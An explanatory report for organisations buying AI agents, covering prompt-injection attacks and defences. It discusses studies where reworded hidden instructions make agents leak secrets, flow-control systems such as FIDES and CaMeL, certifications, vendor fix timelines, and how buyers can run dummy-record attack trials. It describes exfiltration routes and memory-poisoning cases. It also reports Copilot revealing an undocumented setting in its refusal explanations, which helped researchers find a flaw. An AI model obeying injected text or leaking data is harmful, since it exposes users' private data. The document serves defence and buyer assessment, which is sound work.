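Vendors can build in a classifier that scans incoming material for injections. Anthropic's checks for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive on-screen elements, and when it flags one, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. Microsoft's equivalent is Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A classifier strict enough to catch disguised requests, like those Microsoft's missed in EchoLeak, risks blocking legitimate mail. David C is particularly wary of filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

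Published tests have tended to overstate how well all of these methods work. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Attackers who could adjust their attempts got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, and the 500 participants in a human competition defeated every one. As with Gray Swan's competition, these rates probably overstate the everyday risk.

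### The Framing Gap: why rewording matters

Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on its wording in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent an invented secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted site, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tools were fakes that recorded what it tried to send. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained an injection.

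GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded the request to make including the secret look like a routine technical requirement, or to make the attacker's site look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40 percent of these trials, including every trial of two of the versions. Five of the six models in the study were far more vulnerable to the reworded attacks than to the openly worded ones.

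Paraphrases of the same idea had success rates from 0 to 100 percent for one version. An attacker who tried three of those paraphrases would have about a 96 percent chance that at least one worked. The hardest part is finding the first working attack. Thirteen new pretexts failed in all 130 trials, but when the researchers put a different pretext into a page that already worked, it succeeded up to 60 percent of the time.

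The confidentiality rule in the agent's written instructions did little to protect the secret. Removing it raised the success rate of reworded attacks only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent. A stricter rule, which listed forbidden ways of passing on the secret and banned disclosure "in any form", cut the rate to zero. With the same list but without those three words, the rate was 48.8 percent, so a vendor could hardly rely on this safeguard.

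Rahman and Kim also compared defences on an agent built on a small open Llama model:

| Defence | Reworded attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page supplied through a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in that channel | 32.5% |
| One model plans and another reads the page | 0% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 0%, by design |

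The rates above zero show that SecAlign left the agent vulnerable, although it blocked all 20 attempts at a crude injection of the kind it was built to stop. Identical runs in the study could differ by about 13 points, so these rates are not evidence that separate channels make the agent more vulnerable.

A classifier did better, flagging all 80 reworded attacks and no clean pages, but the researchers had told it exactly what to look for and regard that result as an upper limit. The finished ChatGPT product also resisted all 48 attacks they tried, though they could not tell whether a filter, a different model or something else was responsible.

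The models in this study are old or small, so its percentages do not apply to current products. ReLeak and AgentRedBench showed that the pattern has persisted beyond those models.

### Designs that limit what a stranger's text can do

A vendor can instead assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs:

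| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do, or what the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot reason about what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Hidden text can alter the contents of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious file can get itself wrongly selected |
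| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The reader can return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program before any untrusted text arrives, and software runs it | Hidden text can alter the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Hidden text in retrieved documents needs another defence |

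For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern. Each restricts the agent to tasks that fit the design. The researchers accept this limit because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees.

### Information-flow control: FIDES and CaMeL

Even when the planner is separated from the reader, a false address can still reach the tool that sends email. Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches one label to data for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.

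When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who could read every ingredient may read the result:

readers of the result = (readers of *x*) ∩ (readers of *y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a note, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES, use two rules:

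- **Trusted action:** the decision to use the tool, and any detail that matters, such as the recipient, must come from trusted sources.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it.

Actions such as changing a password must satisfy the trusted-action rule. Sending data out must satisfy either that rule or the other one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies similar controls to an agent's command line, explains that this still lets the user share a private document with someone new but prevents an attacker's text from making the agent do so.

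FIDES stores a stranger's email in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model does not see. If the planner read the email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. A second model, which has no tools, can read the contents and extract what the task needs. It can also give the planner a yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but the software then restricts what it may do next.

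Google DeepMind's CaMeL takes a similar approach. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The software running the program records the source and permitted readers of every value, and allows or denies each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan cannot change in response to what the agent finds, whereas a FIDES plan can. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

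### "Send the report to the address in this email"

Suppose an employee gives this request to an assistant with FIDES-style controls.

1. The planner reads the request and decides to fetch the email, extract an address, fetch the report and send it.
2. The software stores the email's text in a variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The model without tools finds the address. The software stores that too, still labelled untrusted.
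4. The software fetches the report, along with the list of people who may read it.
5. The planner asks to send the report to the stored address. The software looks up the real address and checks the two rules.

A hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox achieves nothing, because the planner never reads it and the model that does has no tools. The attacker's better option is to supply a false address. A dual LLM design without labels would send the report there. With labels, the result depends on who chose the recipient and who may read the report:

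| Source of the address | May the recipient read the report? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee typed it | No | The software sends it, because the employee chose the recipient |
| The email | Yes | The software sends it, because the recipient already has access |
| The email | No | The software blocks it or asks the employee |

The last row covers both thieves and genuine new customers because the software cannot tell them apart. Asking the employee is reasonable in this case if the prompt shows the full address and that it came from the email. TechSpot reports that CaMeL can likewise block an action or ask for confirmation when it involves data from an untrusted source.

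### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, an agent with no defence fell for 152 attacks. FIDES with its rules switched on fell for none, after the researchers discounted three that the benchmark had counted as successes. The rules also prevented a good deal of legitimate work:

| Tasks completed when nobody was attacking | No defence | FIDES with rules |
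|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The rules should block some of the lost tasks, such as making a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file. Others failed because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

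Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of undefended agents, while Rahman and Kim point to substantially larger losses when the right action depends on what the agent reads. This is true of much office work, including answering a customer's question or acting on a referral.

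Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems that enforce rules, because an undefended agent should be asking a person to approve every risky action. They counted approvals as well as completed tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. When nobody was available to give approval, the agent without labels completed 24.3 percent of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a new version that tells the planner about the rules in advance, completed 59.1 percent.

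Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the employee approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a mistaken approval would also cover every instruction hidden in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious requests, which most testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts failed to do. Users might pay more attention to fewer prompts, but the researchers left the design of those prompts to future work.

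The guarantee also has limits:

- It depends on correct labels. If a hospital lets all staff open a spreadsheet of patients, the software will allow the assistant to send it to any of them.
- It does not keep answers accurate. A hostile email can still cause the reading model to write a false or empty summary.
- It assumes that the tools are honest, so it does not cover instructions hidden in a connector's own description.
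- An observer may learn a little from which actions the agent takes, even when the data stays private.

Defences also have to handle forged facts. Choi and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time against strong agent defences, but data disguised as trusted information succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. FIDES can label an email's sender and body separately, which is more precise than separating instructions from data, but the software has to assign those labels before a model interprets the text.

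Prudentia, *CaMeLoT* and *Flowsh* are research systems from 2026. Kolluri and colleagues describe a simpler rule in a commercial product, GitHub Copilot Chat, which can read without the user's approval but needs it for other tool calls. The rule does not depend on where the data came from or where it is going.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Vendors can apply a coarser rule without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent be able to do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta recommends this rule until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections.

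In Meta's example, the vendor of an email assistant could let it read only mail from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient. An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta, mainly by adding "change state", which covers harm other than theft. Willison liked the rule but objected to a diagram that marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage without any private data. An agent that reads public reviews and edits a company's website, for example, could publish an attacker's text.

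That objection matters less for data theft, because theft requires access to the data. A bigger problem for employers is that the most useful assistants need all three properties, so they still need human approval under the rule. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly and that approval works poorly for background tasks. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

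### Fixed limits on how data can leave

Some limits work regardless of what the model has read. If the chat window never loads images from other servers, an answer cannot send data out through an image address. Users lose outside logos and charts, which matters little in most offices. This change would have blocked the routes that data took out in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but not the saved-file and code routes in ReLeak. Vendors therefore have to apply similar limits to previews, documents and sandboxes. For web requests, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that the agent has composed.

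Checking the destination is more reliable than searching outgoing data for secrets. Rahman and Kim built a filter that blocked any message containing their secret, then asked the model to disguise the secret before sending it. The filter reduced successful leaks only from 56.7 to 50.0 percent. A better version reversed the disguises Rahman and Kim had anticipated, but an unanticipated one got through every time. Data loss prevention (DLP) software that looks for patterns such as patient numbers could have the same weakness.

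An allowlist restricts where a tool can send data, whatever the data looks like, so disguising the data does not get around it. It suits a tool that only saves notes to a patient's chart much better than one that writes to new customers. The vendor must also ensure that no permitted site forwards data or stores it in a stranger's account, because attackers used both weaknesses to get around earlier allowlists.

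### Will better models be enough?

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He therefore advises limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model, and not using a language model where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protection, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

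OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, writing that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could keep reducing the real-world risk, according to a longer excerpt from the same statement in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

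Others expect more from the models. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI, whom it did not name, still said prompt injection could be fixed. Anthropic's published position was more careful. In November 2025 the company called the problem "far from" solved, but it aimed for agents that could do high-value work without significant risk from injection.

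These positions are partly compatible, because a risk can become insignificant for many uses without reaching zero. The 2026 results support the optimists on how often attacks succeed, since the best models now resist most known attacks. They do not support the idea that a model alone can guarantee protection, because the stronger version of Shade still broke Claude Opus 5 in every coding scenario. That assessment would change only if attackers who had trained against the newest model failed repeatedly, and even that would not prove the model secure.

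Vendors can defend against data theft now with software that checks the data's labels and destination. This software can block a forbidden transfer even when an attacker has fooled the model. Better models still help because they complete more tasks within the rules, as o1 did when it replaced GPT-4o in FIDES.

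## What can a buyer check about an AI agent vendor?

Vendors can limit where an agent sends data, but buyers can rarely inspect the software that enforces the limits. They have to judge from audit reports, the vendor's answers to questions, its record of handling flaws, and their own tests. Audit reports are the easiest to obtain, but most leave out prompt injection.

### What certificates and questionnaires cover

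| Assurance | What it covers | Does anyone test for prompt injection? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over customer data | Not normally | The examination should be yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages AI | No | Audits are yearly, without attack tests |
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | The vendor's own answers to 320 questions | No outsider does | No outside test |
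| AIUC-1 certificate | One or more named agents | Yes | Before certification, then quarterly |

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the accountants' body behind these reports, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. A report can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two vendors' reports may cover different things. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that prompt injection is outside SOC 2's scope.

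Some SOC 2 reports are poor evidence even of ordinary security. Software companies now promise them in weeks or even hours. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, describes template reports that differ only in the client's logo. A buyer should ask for the full report, check that it covers the AI product, and see whether the accountant tested the controls or took the vendor's word for them.

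A buyer can check whether a vendor is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management systems of organisations that supply or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). A certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year, according to TrustAtlas' *ISO 42001*. The auditor checks whether the vendor has a process for handling AI risks, but a vendor with a good process could still have a vulnerable product. Parsons writes in *AI Penetration Testing* that few organisations test whether their AI controls work. Parsons is a security consultant at LRQA, which promotes such tests.

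The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, released the current version of its AI questionnaire in June 2026. Vendors use it to assess themselves, and it has a section for evidence. Bregkou (2026) explains in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that the control list behind the questionnaire includes prompt injection. Vendors can publish their answers in a free registry, which helps small buyers. But a "Level 1" listing involves no outside audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, and the extra "Valid-AI-ted" badge means only that software has checked the answers. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, but the Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for attack testing only "where applicable", so a buyer still has to ask whether it took place.

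#### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. Schellman, one of the firms that audit for the certificate, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the vendor find and close gaps, then attacks the agent with techniques that include prompt injection. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence. The audit that BSI, another of these firms, offers in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers only policies, processes and operational controls, so the outside auditor may not see the attacks happen.

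Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the test library at more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. The certificate lasts 12 months if the agent passes a technical test each quarter. AIUC has not published what happens if an agent fails one. Mindgard sells attack testing, so it benefits when vendors seek this certificate.

The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools. A company could certify its customer-service bot and display the badge beside an untested email assistant. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated paid their fees. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Mindgard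 reports that AIUC earns commission while a partner insurer pays the claims, so that incentive is real but indirect.

It is also unclear how much of the quarterly testing concerns hidden instructions. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a required programme of tests against prompt injection but gives no interval, whereas its entries for harmful and out-of-scope outputs specify tests at least every three months. Bregkou adds that the standard's second-quarter 2026 version had no control requiring protection against prompt injection as such. Her employer runs a competing scheme, but the distinction between testing and protection matters because a vendor can run a test without fixing what it finds. A buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results, the model version and tools they cover, and the number of attacks that arrived through email or documents.

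Hospitals may also come across HITRUST, whose security certifications are common in American healthcare. Under its requirement for testing AI systems, assessors look for measures of how often the tests take place and what they include. As with AIUC-1, a hospital can learn more from the test results than from the certificate.

### Questions that reveal exposure

A vendor should be able to answer these questions in writing, for the product and settings the buyer will use.

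| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read? | A list of sources, each of which an administrator can switch off | "Whatever the user can access" |
| What outside text reaches it? | Email, attachments, invitations, web pages and connector results, listed separately | "Only your own company's data" |
| By which routes can data leave? | Every route, including images, saved files, code and background services, with the limit on each | "All data is encrypted" |
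| What runs without approval? | A list of actions, and proof that approval comes before any effect | "A human is always in the loop" |
| What is on by default? | A list, with new features off until the customer enables them | "You get improvements automatically" |
| Which other companies receive the data? | Names, what each receives and how long each keeps it | "Trusted partners" |
| What do the logs show? | A sample showing what the agent read, which tools it used and the full text it sent | "A complete audit trail", with no sample |
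| How often do attacks succeed? | Rates for each tool, after one attempt and after many, with the buyer's safeguards on | "We block 99 percent of attacks" |

The poor answers may all be true. An email assistant reads only the company's own data if the vendor counts every email in the mailbox as company data, including those from strangers. Encryption protects messages in transit, even when the assistant is sending them to an attacker.

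A vendor can also be wrong about its product's security limits. Microsoft's documentation described Copilot's code sandbox as closed to network traffic until Cato's researchers sent data out of it. For each limit a vendor claims, the buyer should ask who has tried to get past it and when.

Buyers can check some of a vendor's answers in the product's settings. In Notion AI, for example, PromptArmor found that administrators could restrict connectors and turn off web search for the whole workspace. Requiring confirmation before web requests was a personal setting, so it would protect only the employees who found and enabled it.

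The question about other companies should cover every company that handles a prompt. Vendors often rent the model from one company and run it on another's servers, and each company may keep its own copy of the prompt. A buyer that asked only about Notion would have missed Fireworks AI, whose breach exposed some Notion AI conversations.

The attack rates also have to be for the kind of product being sold. VentureBeat compared the figures developers had published by February 2026. In one coding test, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 57.1 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, with safeguards on. OpenAI and Google did not break down their figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 by task and number of attempts, so a vendor using those models would have had to run its own tests to provide such rates.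 It should run them anyway, because the developer's figures do not cover the vendor's own connectors and filters.

### How vendors have handled reports of flaws

A vendor's past conduct is harder to polish than its answers. The dates below run from the researchers' first report.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | December 5, 2025 | First repair December 9, 2025 | 4 days |
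| Notion AI | December 24, 2025 | January 7, 2026 | 14 days |
| Claude file upload | October 25, 2025 | Still open in Cowork on January 15, 2026 | More than 82 days |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, sandbox | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
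| ReLeak, saved file | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, Bing image | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

The ReLeak times are ranges because Faisal gives only the period in which Cato sent its three reports.

Superhuman acknowledged its report on the Friday night it arrived, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday, and released the first repair on Tuesday. PromptArmor ranked this response in the "top percentile" of those it had seen. PromptArmor reported further problems on January 5, and Superhuman fixed them six days later. Switching off the features kept customers largely out of danger while the engineers worked. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor how soon it reduced the danger from any past flaw and how soon it finished the repair.

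HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts security reports for its clients, closed the report as "Not Applicable" before Notion's own team saw it, according to an update from PromptArmor. Notion learned of the flaw when PromptArmor published it, and fixed it that night. Its engineers responded quickly, but Notion was still responsible for choosing who screened its reports. A buyer can ask whether the people who sort a vendor's reports know what prompt injection is, and whether the vendor's rules for researchers treat it as a valid finding.

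Anthropic released Cowork, a product for office workers, with the file-upload flaw it already knew about. Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw 80 days earlier, on October 25, 2025, according to Breached.company, and Anthropic had acknowledged his report. Anthropic labelled Cowork a "research preview" with unique risks and told users to keep sensitive files away from it. However, it also encouraged people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, as PromptArmor pointed out, and many people keep sensitive files there. Anthropic later fixed Cowork and published a frank account of the mistake, which few vendors do.

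IBM's case offers little evidence of how quickly it fixes flaws. After PromptArmor published the flaw in Bob, IBM said it could find no record that anyone had notified it directly, according to Breached.company, which lists this as an "awareness failure". That label seems harsh, because a company can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to it, and Bob was still in a closed test. A buyer can more usefully check whether a researcher can easily find the right address for reporting flaws to IBM.

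#### CoSnitch

The longest delay was over CoSnitch, a set of three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link could make Copilot follow an attacker's instructions as soon as the page opened. Copilot could then search accounts the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and fetch a web address containing the results. The third flaw let hidden text on a web page add a lasting instruction to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary, and the instruction remained even if the user changed their password.

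The researchers found the first flaw by asking Copilot why a link could not run instructions without the user's consent. Copilot gave a technical reason with each refusal, and one included an undocumented setting that allowed a link to do this.

Eight months is a long time to leave such a flaw open, but Fame Systems reports that Microsoft quietly made a partial fix in February. According to ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities*, Varonis saw no sign of real attacks, and Microsoft said that enterprise customers were unaffected. An employer could still have lost data if an employee had connected a work account to the personal version.

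#### Reading the record fairly

The times in the table are a rough guide. Superhuman could turn off a feature in one email program, while Microsoft had to change services that millions of people use for many purposes. Blocking one address takes less time than redesigning a sandbox. The table also leaves out unpublished flaws.

Details in press reports need checking too. Some outlets reported that SearchLeak had a severity score of 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web looked up the entry and found 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score.

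Even when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, there is a period when it knows about the flaw and its customers don't. Researchers sensibly keep quiet during this period so that criminals can't use the details, but as a result, hospitals using Copilot in September 2026 had no way to know that two routes for stealing their data were still open.

### A trial with dummy records

A buyer can also test the product by attacking it. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* requires its agencies to test AI systems with incorrect or harmful inputs and recommends attack testing. VentureBeat suggests commissioning an independent test before deployment and checking the vendor's claims against the results for 30 days before giving the agent more to do.

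The buyer first needs the vendor's written permission and a separate account with no real data. The buyer fills the account with invented records, each containing a unique marker such as a made-up phone number. Testers then email the account from outside and plant harmless instructions in the messages, such as an instruction to send one invented record to a mailbox the buyer controls. Other staff ask the assistant ordinary questions about their mail.

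For every attempt, the testers should note whether the assistant read the planted email, whether it followed the instruction, and whether a record left the account. If they don't check that the email was read, a filter that happened to delete the test emails would look like a perfect defence. They can then judge the model by how often it followed the instruction, and the limits around it by how often a record left the account.

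The number of attempts determines what a clean result is worth. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the highest success rate *p* that would still produce *n* failures in a row one time in twenty is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all of which failed | Success rate the trial cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Three hundred attempts is a reasonable target, but sending one email 300 times would not meet it. Varying the wording is more useful than adding repeats. Suppose the testers write 30 different emails and send each ten times. If each email either always works or always fails, they have effectively made 30 attempts, and the limit is 9.5 percent.

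Most buyers are also poor attackers, and crude instructions fail against current models, so an amateur trial can make a weak product look strong. A simpler test is for the buyer to act as the user and openly ask the assistant to send an invented record to an outside address, show an image from an unknown server, or save a file with an outside link. If the software blocks the request, the protection does not depend on the model detecting an attack. If the request succeeds, the buyer has found a way data might leave and should ask what would stop a hidden instruction from using it. Success alone does not mean the product failed the test, because some products properly let a user take an action that they would block if it were requested by instructions in an email.

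The buyer should set the pass mark before testing starts. A strict but workable one is that no invented record leaves without approval in 300 attempts, that staff can work out from the logs what happened in 20 randomly chosen attempts, and that the assistant still completes at least 90 percent of its ordinary tasks. Without the last condition, a tool that refuses everything could pass.

### Terms to put in the contract

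The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to write their audit requirements for vendors into contracts and to review the arrangements every year. For an agent that reads outside text, these terms are worth asking for:

- **Incidents:** The vendor reports any injection that may have exposed the customer's data within a fixed time, such as 48 hours, even if it has not confirmed a theft.
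- **Changes:** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new feature, a different model or another company that will receive data. New features stay off until the customer enables them.
- **Testing:** The customer may attack its own test account, and may repeat the tests after a major change.
- **Logs:** The customer can export a record of what the agent read and sent, including the text, for at least a year.
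- **Deletion:** The vendor deletes prompts, files and the agent's memory on request and when the contract ends, and has its suppliers do the same.

CoSnitch shows why an assistant's memory is worth checking. A customer could have deleted its files and changed its passwords and still had an attacker's instruction stored there.

The figures in the list are starting points for negotiation. A vendor may reasonably refuse to give 30 days' notice before an urgent security fix, and storing the full text of messages for a year creates another collection of sensitive data to protect.

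### An email assistant for a clinic

Suppose a clinic with 12 staff is considering an assistant that summarises mail, drafts replies and books appointments. The vendor has a SOC 2 report and will sign a business associate agreement (BAA). The product and all the figures are invented.

| Question | The vendor's answer | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The mailbox, the calendar and a shared folder | Excludes the folder, which booking does not require |
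| Outside text | Any email, attachment or invitation | Accepts this, because patients have to be able to write |
| Routes out | Replies and calendar invitations; outside images never load | Tests both routes and checks the claim about images |
| Without approval | Invitations go out automatically, but replies need a click | Asks for approval of invitations to new addresses |
| Defaults | Web search is on | Turns it off |
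| Other companies | A model developer and a hosting company | Asks how long each keeps the text, and whether the vendor has a BAA with each |
| Logs | Actions for 30 days, without the text | Asks for the text and a longer period |
| Attack rate | "99 percent blocked" | Asks which attacks, on which tools and after how many attempts |

The clinic then makes 300 attempts, using 30 emails, and the product fails the test. The assistant follows the planted instruction in 12 attempts, or 4 percent. In ten of these it drafts a reply containing an invented patient's details, which is sent only if someone clicks. In the other two it puts the details in a calendar invitation and sends the invitation to the testers' outside mailbox.

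The vendor agrees to require approval for invitations to new addresses, and the clinic repeats the trial. The assistant follows the instruction 11 times, but no data gets out. It now meets the first part of the pass mark, although the model is about as easy to mislead as before. The clinic's safety depends on a receptionist noticing another patient's details in a draft, perhaps late on a busy afternoon. If that seems too much to ask, the clinic could stop using drafted replies and keep the summaries.

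The remaining obstacle is how long the vendor keeps its logs. If the vendor won't keep them longer, the clinic will have no record of a theft it discovers five weeks later, and it might have to notify every patient whose information is in the mailbox.

### What no amount of checking can settle

A trial covers only the version of the product that the buyer tested. If a vendor changes its assistant every week, about 13 versions will appear between quarterly AIUC-1 tests, and any of them could use a different model or create a new way for data to leave. The buyer can repeat a short version of its trial after each change it hears about, but vendors do not announce every change to a filter or a prompt.

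Even a careful buyer might not have found the flaws that researchers did. ReLeak required a specialist team that used AI agents to search for wording that worked, and part of the attack ran on servers that customers can't examine. A clinic that tried 300 attacks on Copilot that summer could easily have seen them all fail.

Vendors seldom negotiate with small buyers. A 12-person clinic will usually get the standard contract and logs, and the vendor may not answer its questions. Certification doesn't solve this, because Mindgard considers AIUC-1 realistic mainly for large businesses, so the smaller vendors that sell to clinics may not have it. Clinics could share the cost of a trial through a professional association, which would also have more influence with a vendor. Otherwise, a small buyer's main option is to choose a product that can do less.

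## Which controls have organisations adopted, and what do they stop?

An organisation can also limit what a product does by changing its settings. Some settings keep strangers' text away from the assistant, while others reduce the private data it can find or the ways it can send data out. Logs and training help staff notice a theft. Surveys suggest that most organisations using AI have only a few of these controls.

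### What the surveys found

The most reliable figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, because it used a random sample and its sponsors sell no security products. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Among the 31 percent that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24 percent had security practices for it, 38 percent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 percent had no plans. The question was about security practices in general, so the figures don't measure the use of specific controls. The survey also excluded most public bodies, including NHS trusts.

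Araullo's *UK firms race to adopt AI faster than they can govern it* reports research by the insurer QBE in which 97 percent of UK firms were using or exploring AI. Of those using it, 35 percent had a formal AI policy. The government's figure for AI use is much lower, probably because it covers many very small businesses.

For individual controls, the most detailed figures come from a study that IBM (2026) sponsored and the Ponemon Institute carried out. It covered 602 organisations worldwide that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the results with the previous year's:

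| Control | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying an AI tool | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance software | 39% | 33% |
| An AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Attack testing | 22% | 25% |

Each year's study uses a different sample, so these falls do not prove that organisations abandoned controls. The percentages also may not apply to organisations in general, because the researchers chose participants by judgement.

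Only 40 percent of the organisations restricted access to their AI models and data. Among those with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper access controls. This suggests that access controls help, though organisations without them may have other security weaknesses too. Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. However, the organisations reported their incidents in confidence, so outsiders cannot check how they identified the cause.

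### An inventory of tools and connections

An inventory lists each AI tool, what it can read and where it can send data. Administrators need this list because they can only restrict connectors they know about, although it does not stop a theft by itself. Security incidents involving unapproved AI affected 43 percent of the organisations in IBM's study, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

ComplexDiscovery recommends finding out which AI tools employees use before writing a policy, because a policy will not show who is pasting customer records into a chatbot. It suggests checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. For agents already inside Microsoft 365, Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* describes a report of which agents, including those from outside suppliers, have opened SharePoint content. An administrator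 can then restrict those agents' access.

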